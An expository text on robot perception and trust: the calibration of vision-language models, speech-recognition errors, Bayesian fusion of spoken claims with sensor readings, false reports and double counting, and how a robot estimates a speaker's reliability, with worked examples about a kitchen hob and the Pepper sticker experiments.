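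In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) asked two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to state their confidence on 13 sets of questions about images. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 42.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 40.1 for the larger. Most of the sets test mathematics or logic, which a kitchen robot seldom needs. On A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday photographs, the gaps were only 2.2 and 5.7 points, respectively.

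Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had over 90% confidence in all 2,000 of its answers on each of two tests, but it was right 91.1% of the time on COCO and only 55.6% of the time on VQAv2. A robot that accepted every reading above 90% would have accepted all the wrong answers. A much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was underconfident on COCO. It was right 92.2% of the time, but its confidence was mostly between 37% and 63%.

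A low calibration error does not guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but the number would never help a robot pick out the wrong answers. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports nearly this pattern in Qwen2-VL-2B. On clear images, the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.49, about that of a coin toss. A second score, taken from the model's internal signals, reached 0.92 on the same answers, yet the two scores looked alike on a standard calibration chart. In severe low light, the calibration error of both rose above 0.6.

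Replacing the model's stated confidence with its internal score does not always work. The uninformative confidence in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* was internal, since it came from the probabilities the model gave to its words. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that a Qwen model was consistently more confident when its predictions were correct, while for InternVL the pattern changed with the type of input. Designers therefore have to test the particular model on the kind of scene the robot will meet.

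Training can reduce the calibration error. Xiao and colleagues had the model give one confidence for what it saw and another for its reasoning, because a wrong answer can come from either. They combined the two with a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower value. A confidence of 0.3 for seeing and 0.9 for reasoning gives 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6. To train the confidence for seeing, they masked most of the image and measured how much the model's description depended on the image. If masking made little difference, the model was probably relying on what such scenes usually contain, and the training rewarded lower confidence. The calibration error fell to 0.098 for the smaller model and 0.071 for the larger.

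*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested the same method and found that the lower error was partly misleading. The model's stated confidence still depended little on what it had reported seeing. The model may have become better at recognising which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which would improve the average but would not help a robot detect a current problem such as a smear on the lens.

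The models above whose sizes are given all have eight billion parameters or fewer, so the largest current models may do better. Evidence from robot tasks is less detailed but similar. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested how well eight models judged their own progress on a task. All eight were overconfident, though their confidence still tended to be higher when they were right. A simple rescaling that kept the confidence scores in the same order greatly reduced the calibration error. For instance, if readings with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the robot can treat their confidence as 70%. The paper recommends using the corrected score to decide when to check again, and warns that showing people the raw score could lead them to trust the robot too much. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that current robot demonstrations do not guarantee calibrated perception in general.

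### When the robot does not see something

Suppose a person says there is a cup on the table and the robot does not see one. How much this counts against the claim depends on how likely the robot was to see the cup if it was there. Suppose the robot's detector finds a cup 90% of the time when it is in view and never reports a cup that is absent. If the cup is equally likely to be on either half of the table and the robot can see only one half, the robot has a 45% chance (half of 90%) of finding it and a 55% chance of missing it. If the robot can see the whole table, its chance of missing the cup is only 10%.

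Finding no cup is much stronger evidence that a table has none when the robot can see the whole table. If 100 of 200 tables have a cup, a robot that sees half of each table will find nothing on the 100 tables without a cup and on 55 of the others, so about 35% of the tables where it found nothing (55 of 155) do have one. A robot that sees the whole of each table misses only 10 cups, so the figure falls to about 9% (10 of 110). In both cases, a sighting would settle the matter because the detector in this example never reports a cup that isn't there, though real detectors sometimes do.

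How much a sensor reading counts against a claim also depends on what exactly the person said. If they say the cup is on the half of the table that the robot cannot see, then seeing no cup on the visible half is no evidence against them. If they say it is on the visible half, the robot would miss it only 10% of the time, so not seeing it is evidence against the claim.

The same reasoning applies when the robot agrees with someone. "The floor is dry" and "the road behind the car is clear" are both claims that something is absent. Seeing no water or no cyclist is weak support for them unless the robot had a complete view. The robot also needs to know its detection rate in the current conditions. Clear water on pale tiles is much harder to see than a cup, and a rate measured in daylight may be far too high at night.

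### The claim also arrives through a sensor

A robot receives a spoken claim only through a microphone, which measures sound, and a speech recogniser, which turns the sound into words. The recogniser can drop a word, replace one or add one that nobody spoke. If it drops "not", "the hob is not off" becomes "the hob is off".

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) measured it for speakers close to the microphone and for speakers in simulated furnished rooms, about four metres away on average. Across 15 leading systems, the rate averaged 4.4% close to the microphone. In the rooms, it averaged 10.1% with little noise, 20.5% with more, and 41.3% with the most. It rose by another one to three percentage points when speakers moved around.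 A household robot that hears somebody call from across a noisy kitchen faces conditions closer to those in the noisier simulated rooms.

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested 11 current speech recognition systems and found error rates between 38.7% and 94.9% when the microphone was far away and other people were talking. Most of the errors were missing words. They also found that words can be lost before they reach the recogniser, because many applications use a small program to discard audio that seems to be silence. When the researchers added one to their own installation of Whisper, a widely used recogniser, its error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. The remaining text may show no sign that anything is missing. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, but they have released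 their code and transcripts.

Speech recognisers can also output words that nobody said, so a robot that relies on one could receive a claim that nobody made. Mansoor and colleagues tested OpenAI's hosted Whisper-1 on ten clips that contained only silence or background noise, and it produced text for all of them, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." Saini and colleagues found that in the noisiest rooms, the smallest Whisper models repeated phrases or produced whole sentences that nobody had spoken, which took their error rates above 100%.

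The error rate does not show how much meaning survived. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which a recogniser shortens "Um, let's maybe just open the window?" to "Let's open the window?" The error rate is 42.9%, but the request is intact. *SITAR* (2026) gives the opposite example, in which losing one "not" turns a decision against taking a flight into a decision to take it.

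Speech recognisers can miss short answers and negations. *InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on interviews in German. The systems captured between 76% and 93% of the words that express negation, such as "not" and "never". Every system missed at least 13% of one-word lines, most of which were "yes", "no" or a point on a scale. Systems that first divided the recording at pauses missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words. A robot that asks "Is the hob off?" may therefore miss the answer, because the natural reply is a single word.

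Mistakes can also be hard to spot in the text. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) examined a recogniser's errors on non-standard British accents. Just over a quarter of the word substitutions lost the original meaning but still made sense as something the speaker might have said. A planner that receives only the transcript is unlikely to notice such an error.

Speech recognisers also serve some speakers much worse than others. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English in *Connecting the Dots* (2026). The average gap in error rate between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the collections. The gap clearly narrowed over time in only two of the eight, and in one of those it had begun to widen again.

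The problem is similar for people with dysarthria, a difficulty controlling the speech muscles that can result from a stroke or Parkinson's disease. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) found that the best system without special training had an error rate of 13.4%, and that errors rose sharply with the severity of the condition. Telling the models the speaker's diagnosis had little effect or made the transcripts worse, but training on recordings of dysarthric speech cut one model's error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%. A care robot's designers would therefore do better to train its recogniser on such speech than to add a diagnosis to its instructions.

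These errors lower the reliability of the claim that reaches the planner, however reliable the speaker is. Suppose people make 1,000 statements about their hobs, 980 of them true, and the recogniser reverses 5% at random. It turns 49 true statements into false ones and one false statement into a true one. The planner then receives 68 false claims, 49 of which the person stated correctly. A robot that blamed the speakers for all 68 would estimate their accuracy at about 93% instead of 98%. It would underestimate the accuracy of people with accents or impaired speech even more.

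So when a claim conflicts with a sensor reading, the robot should first check whether it heard the person correctly. If the person repeats the claim, that is good evidence of what they said, but little evidence that it is true. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* found that correcting a transcript through dialogue mainly repairs the errors that change its meaning. The robot can decide when to check partly from the speech recogniser's confidence score, which the speech software in HoloAgent-0 passes to the planner. That score needs testing as much as a camera's does. The robot should also avoid relying on a bare "yes" or "no". It could show the transcript on a screen for the person to confirm, or ask them to repeat the whole sentence.

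## Combining a claim with a reading

Suppose the robot has confirmed that the person said "the hob is off", but its camera still reads the hob as on. The robot can calculate the probability that the hob is on using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability from new evidence. It needs the error rates of the camera and the person, and a prior probability, which is how likely the hob was to be on before either source reported.

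### Bayes' rule and the hob

The figures in this example are invented. In homes like this one, the hob is on 20% of the time when the robot comes to wipe it. The camera reads "on" for 95% of the hobs that are on and 5% of those that are off. Residents say the hob is off in 98% of cases when it is off, but also in 20% of cases when it is on, because people forget.

In 1,000 such kitchens, 200 hobs are on and 800 are off. The camera reads "on" for 190 of the hobs that are on and 40 of those that are off, so 83% of its "on" readings are right (190 of 230). Among these 230 hobs, residents say "off" for about 38 of the 190 that are on and about 39 of the 40 that are off. So when the camera reads "on" and the resident says "off", the hob is on in about 49% of kitchens (38 of 77).

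The same calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the hob is on than if it is off. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

*new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the reading × likelihood ratio of the claim*

The camera's ratio is 95 ÷ 5, or 19, and the claim's is 20 ÷ 98, or about 0.20. The new odds are about 0.97 to 1, which is again a probability of 49%. A ratio above 1 makes it more likely that the hob is on, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

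The camera is the stronger source here, since its reading multiplies the odds that the hob is on by 19, while the claim divides them by about 5. But a robot that followed the camera alone would be wrong about half the time, because most hobs were off to begin with. If the robot came just after dinner, when half of all hobs were on, the same reading and claim would give an 80% chance that the hob was on.

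The strength of a claim also depends on its content. These residents say "on" about 80% of the hobs that are on and only 2% of those that are off, so "the hob is on" would multiply the odds that it is on by 40. A robot that stored one overall accuracy score for each speaker would give "on" and "off" claims equal weight.

Residual heat can make the camera's reading much weaker evidence. Suppose many of the hobs that are off were switched off only recently, and the camera therefore reads 30% of off hobs as on, instead of 5%. Its likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 3, and the probability that the hob is on falls from 49% to 14%. Even if the hob is off, the ring may still be too hot to wipe. The robot's best action at either probability depends on how much harm each mistake could do, which a later section covers.

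The robot should set the resident's error rates without using the current reading, as Fricker's advice implies, because the calculation already includes that reading.

### Weighting by precision

The usual way to combine a claim about a quantity with a sensor reading is to average the two, weighting each by its precision. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error. Suppose the robot measures the distance to a cup as 2.0 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and a person says the cup is 3 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The robot's weight is 100 and the person's is 4, so the combined estimate is (100 × 2.0 + 4 × 3) ÷ 104, or 2.04 m. Its standard deviation is 0.098 m, slightly smaller than the robot's own.

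Bayes' rule gives this result if the errors of both sources follow a bell curve, are independent of each other and average out to zero. If the person always overestimates distances by half a metre, the robot should subtract half a metre from the person's estimate before combining it with the sensor reading. Giving the estimate less weight would reduce the effect of the bias without removing it.

The formula also gives a standard deviation of 0.098 m however far apart the two estimates are. If the person said 10 m, the combined estimate would be 2.31 m, and the robot would be as confident as if they had agreed with it exactly. A gap of 8 m suggests that the person means a different cup.

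### Whether both are about the same object

Combining two estimates helps only if they concern the same thing. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* gives the example of a hunter who hears a bird in a tree and sees a branch move. Using the movement helps the hunter locate the bird if the bird caused it, but makes the estimate worse if the wind did.

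Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, modelled how people deal with this problem. Their model treats the number of sources as another unknown. As *Modeling the Perception of Audiovisual Distance* sets out, the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the position on the assumption that there is one source.
2. Estimate it again on the assumption that there are two.
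3. Work out how probable each assumption is.
4. Average the estimates, using those probabilities as weights.

For the cup, suppose the robot initially treats one cup and two cups as equally likely. If there is one cup, the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.51 m, so a gap of 1 m or more would occur only about 5% of the time. If there are two, and the person's cup could be anywhere up to 5 m away, a gap of 3 m is as likely as any other. The probability density at 3 m is about 0.11 per metre for one cup and 0.20 for two, which lowers the probability of one cup from 50% to 36%.

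Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people. Each trial presented a brief flash, a brief burst of noise or both, from any of five positions, and participants reported where each had come from. The flash shifted the reported position of the sound towards its own, but less strongly when the two were further apart. The model, which has four adjustable numbers, explained 97% of the variation in the responses, compared with 56% for a model that always merged the flash and the sound. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, describes the same gradual shift from combining signals to separating them across many studies. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* lists other effects to which researchers have since applied the model, including the illusion that a rubber hand is one's own.

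The participants behaved as if they had started with only a 28% chance that the flash and the sound shared a source. A robot's starting probability should depend on the room. It should be high if the kitchen has one cup and low if it has twelve.

Averaging keeps the typical error small, which suits someone pointing towards a sound better than a robot reaching for a cup. The average would put the cup the person means at about 2.65 m, where neither source places one. The robot should instead keep two possibilities open until it has more evidence. Either there is only one cup, at about 2.04 m, or the person means a second one at about 3 m.

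### Treating a person as a sensor

People usually describe where something is with phrases like "near the door" or "behind the sofa" rather than distances in metres. To use such a phrase, the robot needs the probability that a person would choose it for each place the object might be. Roboticists often model this by giving every available phrase a score at each position, then using a softmax function to convert the scores there into probabilities that add up to 100%. The function raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

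Suppose a person chooses between "next to the door", "near the door" and "far from the door", and at a distance of x metres these phrases have scores of 0, 3x − 3 and 5x − 11. At 2 m the scores are 0, 3 and −1, which gives "near" a probability of 94%. That probability falls to 18% at half a metre, where people would usually say "next to", and to 12% at 5 m, where they would usually say "far from". In practice, researchers fit the numbers in the scores to examples of how people use the phrases.

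Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each position, given the phrase. If the cup is equally likely to be 0.5 m, 2 m or 5 m from the door, the probability that it is 2 m away starts at 33%. It rises to 76% if the person says "it's near the door" and falls to 4% if they say "it's not near the door".

Ahmed, Sample and colleagues (2011) tried this with a real robot in *Categorical Soft Data Fusion via Variational Bayesian Importance Sampling*. The robot searched an indoor area of 5 by 10.5 m for five traffic cones hidden behind walls, and its camera could detect a cone only within a metre. A person at a computer beside the area could see a small part of the area directly and could also see images from the robot. The person used menus to send messages such as "something is behind wall 2" or "nothing is near the robot". The robot combined these messages with its own detections to update a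 map of where the cones might be, then drove to the most probable spot.

In two of the three missions, the team found all five cones in under 15 minutes. In the third, they found four in 15 minutes and the fifth after 21 minutes. In the best search without these messages, the robot found two cones in 15 minutes and three in 20. Three missions are too few for a precise estimate of the benefit, but the difference is large.

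The person sent an average of 61 messages per mission, partly because the robot could not tell which cone a message was about and so gave each positive report less weight. The person had to keep repeating a report to change the robot's estimate for a location. The person was right, but repeating a wrong report would have changed the estimate just as much, since the robot counted each repetition as new evidence.

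A phrase's meaning also depends on the landmark. "In front of the building" covers one area if the building has a single entrance and several areas if it has three. In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to learn such differences from maps. They recruited 56 people to judge whether ten common phrases suited marked points on maps of Bangkok and Washington, DC. On new maps, the network predicted people's answers about as well as rules written by experts. Both had an average score equivalent to giving the actual answer a probability of about 68%. The network's performance varied less than the rules' did, and it made fewer very bad predictions.

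The team then ran 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag, in which a person watched security cameras and typed what they saw. The robot needed 1,054 steps on average when it used both the messages and its own camera, compared with 2,021 with the camera alone and 1,804 with the messages alone. But the screen showed the person where the bag was whenever a security camera had it in view. The study therefore tested how well a robot can use vague reports and provides little evidence about false ones.

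### False reports

*Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (Burks, Loefgren and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which one robot chased another through a mock home while a person watched through cameras and told the pursuing robot where the other one was. In one run, the person mistakenly sent several false reports, and the pursuing robot's estimate of the other's location quickly went from vague but reasonable to wrong. Later reports corrected the estimate, and the pursuing robot still caught the other one.

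Such recovery isn't guaranteed. Because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, a false report that pushes the true location's probability close to zero can leave it there even after good evidence arrives. Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, guard against this by extending the same-object question to spoken reports. A report may describe one of the objects the robot is looking for, describe something else, or be false. If it is false, the robot should keep its earlier belief. The method calculates how probable each explanation is and averages the resulting beliefs.

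For example, suppose one report in ten is false, and a false report is equally likely to use any of five phrases. If the robot estimates from its current belief that a true report would use the phrase it heard only 2% of the time, there is a 53% chance that the report is false. If it estimates 40%, the chance that the report is false is only 5%.

Wakayama and Ahmed simulated a rover looking for four rocks on Mars with an astronaut's help. The astronaut's positive reports were false 10% or 20% of the time, depending on the camera, and often left out details that would have shown which rock they meant. A rover that trusted every report did not find all four rocks in any of 20 runs. It found 1.4 on average, fewer than the 2.4 it found with no reports. With the method above, it found all four in 19 runs. When it acted on only the most probable explanation of each report, it found all four in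 just five runs, which is a good reason to keep track of several explanations.

With this method, the robot judges a report partly by how well it fits what the robot already believes, so it can doubt a true but surprising report and accept a false but expected one. In one of Wakayama and Ahmed's examples, a false report seemed more credible than a true one for this reason. Hume's Indian prince made a similar mistake when he refused to believe true reports of frost because he had never seen it.

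### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the claim and the reading is correct only if the two are conditionally independent. This means that once you know whether the hob is on, knowing the person's claim doesn't help you predict the camera's reading. The person and the camera may still agree most of the time, because both respond to the hob, but their errors must be unrelated.

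Suppose the robot's screen shows "hob on", and the person reads it and says, "The hob's on." They would have said this whether or not the screen was right, so the claim adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 83%. A robot that treated the claim as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 40 and reach 99.5%.

Other kinds of repetition cause the same error. If the resident says "off" a second time without looking again, and the robot counts both statements, the probability that the hob is on falls from 49% to 17%. The drop is the same if the second statement comes from another resident repeating what the first one told them. If two programs analyse the same thermal image and both report "on", counting the two results separately raises the probability from 49% to 95%.

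Residual heat can also link the errors. People are probably most likely to say the hob is off just after turning it off, when the camera is also most likely to mistake heat for power. A false alarm rate averaged over the whole day would then be too low for those moments.

Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) assume in *HARPS* that a drone's sensor and its human helper are conditionally independent. But in their model the helper also knows the drone's current belief about where its target is. The screens in the cone search and the indoor chase showed people the robot's belief too. Someone who is unsure what they saw may lean towards the place the robot already favours, and the robot would then count its own belief as new evidence.

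Human help can still be useful. In a simulated search with 36 participants, a drone caught its target in 97% of runs when people could both answer its questions and volunteer reports, compared with a little under half without a person. The participants could watch seven cameras spread across the area, so much of what they reported was new to the drone.

*Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) uses the term "data incest" for counting the same information more than once when people or machines pass on each other's conclusions. To avoid this, each robot in *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) keeps a separate, time-stamped slot for every other robot's information. A newer message replaces the old contents instead of adding to them, so each measurement counts once, even if it arrives by several routes. A household robot could similarly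 keep a slot for each person's latest claim about the hob.

*Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a robot cannot detect double counting from the outputs alone. Two identical outputs might come from two photographs or from one photograph analysed twice, and a formula that receives only the outputs has to treat both cases alike. The paper's system therefore requires a record of each output's origin. It groups outputs that share an origin, keeps only the lowest support within each group for each possible answer, and then adds the support across groups. If two analyses of one image support "on" with strengths of 6 and 4, they count as 4, and a separate source with a strength of 3 raises the total to 7.

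Jin and colleagues tested the system on recorded scenes of people and robots working together, asking a vision-language model four questions about each camera's view. Copying every answer up to eight times changed none of the system's 720 decisions. The rule is deliberately cautious, since a second analysis of an image can never add support, even if it reveals something the first missed. The system also depends on an accurate record, which, for spoken claims, strengthens Chen and Khalastchi's case for storing the origin of each belief. The record should show whether the person looked at the hob, read the robot's screen or heard the claim from someone else.

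### Where the method fails

The result's accuracy depends on the error rates, which the robot often won't know. In the hob example, the most important unknown is how often people say "off" when the hob is on. If they do so 20% of the time, the probability that the hob is on is 49%. At 5% it would be 20%, and at 50% it would be 71%. Most households rarely leave the hob on by mistake, so there are few cases from which to measure this rate. The next section covers the harder problem of learning the rate for a particular speaker.

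If a robot has to guess how often people are wrong, simulations suggest that it should guess too high rather than too low. Wakayama and Ahmed's rover failed more often when it underestimated the share of false reports than when it overestimated it. In the *HARPS* simulations, overestimating also had a slight advantage. But these were searches, in which doubting a true report mostly wastes time. A care robot that overestimates people's errors may reject a true warning about something its camera missed.

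Bayes' rule also compares only the possibilities that someone has listed. If the hob's switch has failed, the person's reading of the dial as off and the camera's heat measurement can both be correct. A calculation that includes only a working hob that is on and a working hob that is off will treat one of them as mistaken and may never identify the fault. The designers can add a failed switch as a third possibility, with a small prior probability, but they can't list everything that might go wrong in a kitchen.

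Deliberate deception breaks a different assumption behind the error rate, that a speaker's mistakes don't depend on what they want the robot to believe, because a liar chooses which claims to falsify. If someone would say "off" whether or not the hob was on, their claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. Even a one-in-ten chance that the resident is such a person raises the probability that the hob is on from 49% to 58%.

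A person may lie to a robot without malice. One participant in the *HARPS* study knowingly gave the drone false information to steer it away from a town it kept returning to. Once it had left the area, a true report from the same person helped it catch the target. A robot that had measured this person's accuracy on ordinary reports would not have predicted the false one, because they lied only when they wanted to change where the drone went.

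## Judging how reliable a speaker is

The previous section's calculations assumed the speaker's error rates were known. A robot that shares a home with someone can estimate those rates by recording which of their claims prove true, but a tally doesn't show why the others were false. The helper who lied to steer the drone away from a town could have reported accurately. A resident who misreads the dial believes what they say. Someone calling from the hallway may be honest and know the hob well, but be unable to see it.

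### Competence, sincerity and vantage point

Elizabeth Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence, and she counts being badly placed to know as a lack of competence. A robot has good reason to treat vantage point (what the speaker could see, hear or touch from where they were) as a third part, because a person's position changes from minute to minute and a camera can often observe it. People rely heavily on this kind of evidence. 3:16am's *Why Jennifer Nagel's Knowledge Is Relevant For Educational Thinking* describes experiments in which an adult's emotional reaction to an ambiguous object influences infants of about one only if the adult can see the object.

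The robot has to infer competence and sincerity from what people say. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models how young children might do this. In the model, a knowledgeable speaker always believes the truth, and an ignorant one believes something at random. A helpful speaker tries to make the listener share their belief, and an unhelpful one tries to prevent this. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer together what is true, whether the speaker knows it and whether the speaker is helping.

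A simplified version for the hob has only two answers, "on" and "off". Suppose the robot starts with a 90% chance that a resident knows the answer and a 98% chance that they are helpful. A resident who doesn't know the answer guesses, and is right half the time. After one false claim, there is a 74% chance that the resident didn't know and a 26% chance that they knew and misled the robot. After four false claims in a row, the chance that they knew and misled the robot rises to 74%, because a guesser would probably have been right at least once.

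The model does not account for consistent mistakes. A resident who misunderstands the dial's markings could be wrong every time without lying, and a robot using this model would conclude that they were deceiving it. The robot should look for a motive to deceive as well as a pattern of errors. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that children begin to consider motives at around five, when they start to mistrust people whose interests oppose their own, such as opponents in a game.

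### Updating trust from a record

A robot can keep a simple record of a speaker's accuracy with a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible level of accuracy is. Its two numbers act like counts of confirmed and refuted claims, and the estimated accuracy is the first divided by their total. Suppose the robot starts a new resident at Beta(8,2), as if it had already seen eight true claims and two false ones. Its estimate is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. If it then confirms one claim and refutes three, the record becomes Beta(9,5) and the estimate falls to 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) instead uses the method to estimate how much a person trusts a robot.

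The larger the starting counts, the more slowly the robot changes its estimate. Beta(80,20) also has a mean of 0.80, but the same four claims would lower it only to 0.78.

If the resident is equally accurate whether the hob is on or off, the fall from 0.80 to 0.64 means their claim now changes the odds by a factor of 1.8 instead of 4. Otherwise, the robot needs separate counts for hobs that turn out to be on and those that turn out to be off.

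When judging how reliable a speaker is, the robot should count a claim as refuted only if something other than the disputed sensor reading, such as a contact thermometer, has shown it to be false.

The robot's estimate of a speaker's accuracy also depends on which claims it checks. In the previous section's invented kitchens, 95% of residents' "off" claims were true (784 of 824), but only 51% of those made when the camera read "on" were true (39 of 77). A robot that checked only the claims its camera contradicted would conclude that residents were right about half the time. It can avoid this error by estimating general accuracy from claims it picks at random to check.

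### A robot that learns whom to trust

In *Would a robot trust you?* (2019), Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues gave a robot a separate record of each person it met. They extended an earlier model by Massimiliano Patacchiola and Angelo Cangelosi. In *A Developmental Model of Trust in Humanoid Robots* (2018), Patacchiola built that earlier model into a learning system and tested it on the humanoid robot iCub.

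Their test came from a child psychology experiment by Vanderbilt and colleagues, in which 90 children aged three to five watched a video of an adult advising another adult about which of two boxes held a sticker. Some advisers, called helpers, always pointed to the right box, and others, called trickers, always pointed to the wrong one. The same adviser then told the child where to look for a sticker. According to New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?*, three-year-olds trusted 94% of the helpers and 91% of the trickers. Four-year-olds could identify a tricker as a liar but often still followed the advice. Only the five-year-olds applied what they had learned from the video to their own game.

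In the robot version, a person sat across a table from Pepper, another humanoid robot, put a sticker on one of two marked spots and told Pepper where to look. At first, Pepper followed every suggestion, checked whether the sticker was there and stored the result. After six rounds with a person, it built a Bayesian network for them, which is a set of variables linked by probabilities. Its variables were where the person believed the sticker was, where they said it was, where Pepper believed it was and where Pepper would look. Pepper estimated the probabilities by counting the stored results. When it next recognised the person's face, it retrieved their network and searched the spot with the higher probability.

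The network separates what a person believes from what they say, so it can represent the difference between a mistake and a trick. Suppose the sticker is on the right and the person says "left". They are mistaken if they believe it is on the left, but playing a trick if they believe it is on the right. The researchers compared two versions of the robot, one that recorded misleading suggestions as tricks and one that treated every statement as the speaker's belief.

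Both versions followed a helper's suggestion, giving the suggested spot a 65% probability. When a tricker gave the advice, the first version gave 65% to the opposite spot and found the sticker. The second version followed the tricker's advice and was fooled, as the younger children had been.

This experiment did not test whether the robot could tell a mistake from a trick. The people had placed the sticker themselves, so they could hardly be mistaken about where it was, and the first version treated every misleading suggestion as deliberate. The paper is also inconsistent on this point. In one task, Pepper saw the sticker and had to infer what a tricker believed and would say. According to the results table, Pepper inferred that the tricker knew the right spot but would name the wrong one, which is a trick, but according to the text, Pepper inferred that the tricker had a false belief, which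 would make the wrong answer a mistake.

### First impressions of strangers

Pepper has no record of a stranger, so it builds a network from its memories of other people. It gives each memory an importance score:

*importance = |surprise of this episode − average surprise of that person's episodes| ÷ (age of the memory + 1)*

An episode's surprise is −log₂ of its probability, so rarer episodes are more surprising. If someone has helped nine times in ten, their one trick scores nine times as high as a helpful episode of the same age. Pepper discards memories with very low scores and makes one to three copies of each of the rest, with more copies for higher scores. It then draws five memories, adds a mirror image of each with the sticker on the other side, and builds the stranger's network from these ten. The researchers chose ten because far fewer would make the robot gullible and far more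 would make its first impression too hard to change.

In simulations, robots had each met eight people, in mixtures ranging from all helpers to all trickers. They tended to trust a newcomer if they had met mostly helpers, and tended not to if they had met mostly trickers. This is sensible only if the newcomer resembles the people the robot already knows. A robot that the household's children often tease might disbelieve a visiting nurse. Because the robots give extra weight to surprising memories, a few bad experiences could also count for too much.

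The sticker test is also much simpler than a task in a kitchen. The people were always right or always wrong, and looking always showed where the sticker was. Because there were only two possible spots, knowing that someone had lied was enough to locate the sticker. With three spots, a lie would rule out only one. Pepper also had no evidence of its own before it heard the advice, so although the model estimates how reliable a speaker is, the experiment did not test how to weigh a speaker's claim against a sensor reading.

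### What later work added

*A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind* (Patacchiola and Cangelosi, 2022) continued work on robots that learn from reliable people. *The collaborative mind* (Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick, 2021) used trust to decide when a robot should take over a shared task. A person and a robot built a line of four coloured blocks, under the rule that they alternate between blocks from opposite sides of the table. If the robot trusted the person, it handed them the next blocks. If it distrusted them and they had broken the rule, it corrected the line itself. The robot trusted anyone with at least as many successes as failures, and it counted both mistakes and deliberate violations as failures.

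Because of the Covid-19 lockdown, the researchers tested this only in simulation. Across seven simulated partners, trust raised the success rate by an average of 33 percentage points over a robot that never intervened. With a partner who always failed, the rate rose from zero to 97%. But with a partner who succeeded 80% of the time, the rate stayed at 80%, because the robot never lost trust and never corrected the failures. That is a serious weakness in a home, where most people are right most of the time. A robot that weighed each claim against its other evidence could catch some of those errors without distrusting the person in general.

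One partner succeeded 50 times and then failed 50 times. The robot still trusted this partner at the end, because it had started with four positive memories and so counted 54 successes against 50 failures. Its first impressions did little lasting harm, though. When it began by distrusting a partner who succeeded 80% of the time, the success rate was 81%, because real experience soon outweighed the initial distrust.

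### Old records, short records and other topics

A robot can adapt faster if it gradually forgets old results, for example by multiplying both counts by 0.95 before adding each new one. The partner who turned from success to failure would then lose the robot's trust after 13 failures, instead of keeping it through all 50. The drawback is that the record never carries more weight than about 20 recent results, however long it is. After some changes, the robot should start a new record instead of gradually forgetting the old one. A resident's record with an old hob may say little about how well they read the display on a new one, and a record from before a stroke may be out of date the day after it.

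Short records also mislead. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 26% chance of being right six times in a row, so six rounds of the sticker game could make them look infallible. Starting from Beta(8,2) guards against this, since six confirmed claims raise the estimate only to 0.88. But with so few claims, much of the estimate still comes from the starting counts, so the robot should also record how little evidence it has.

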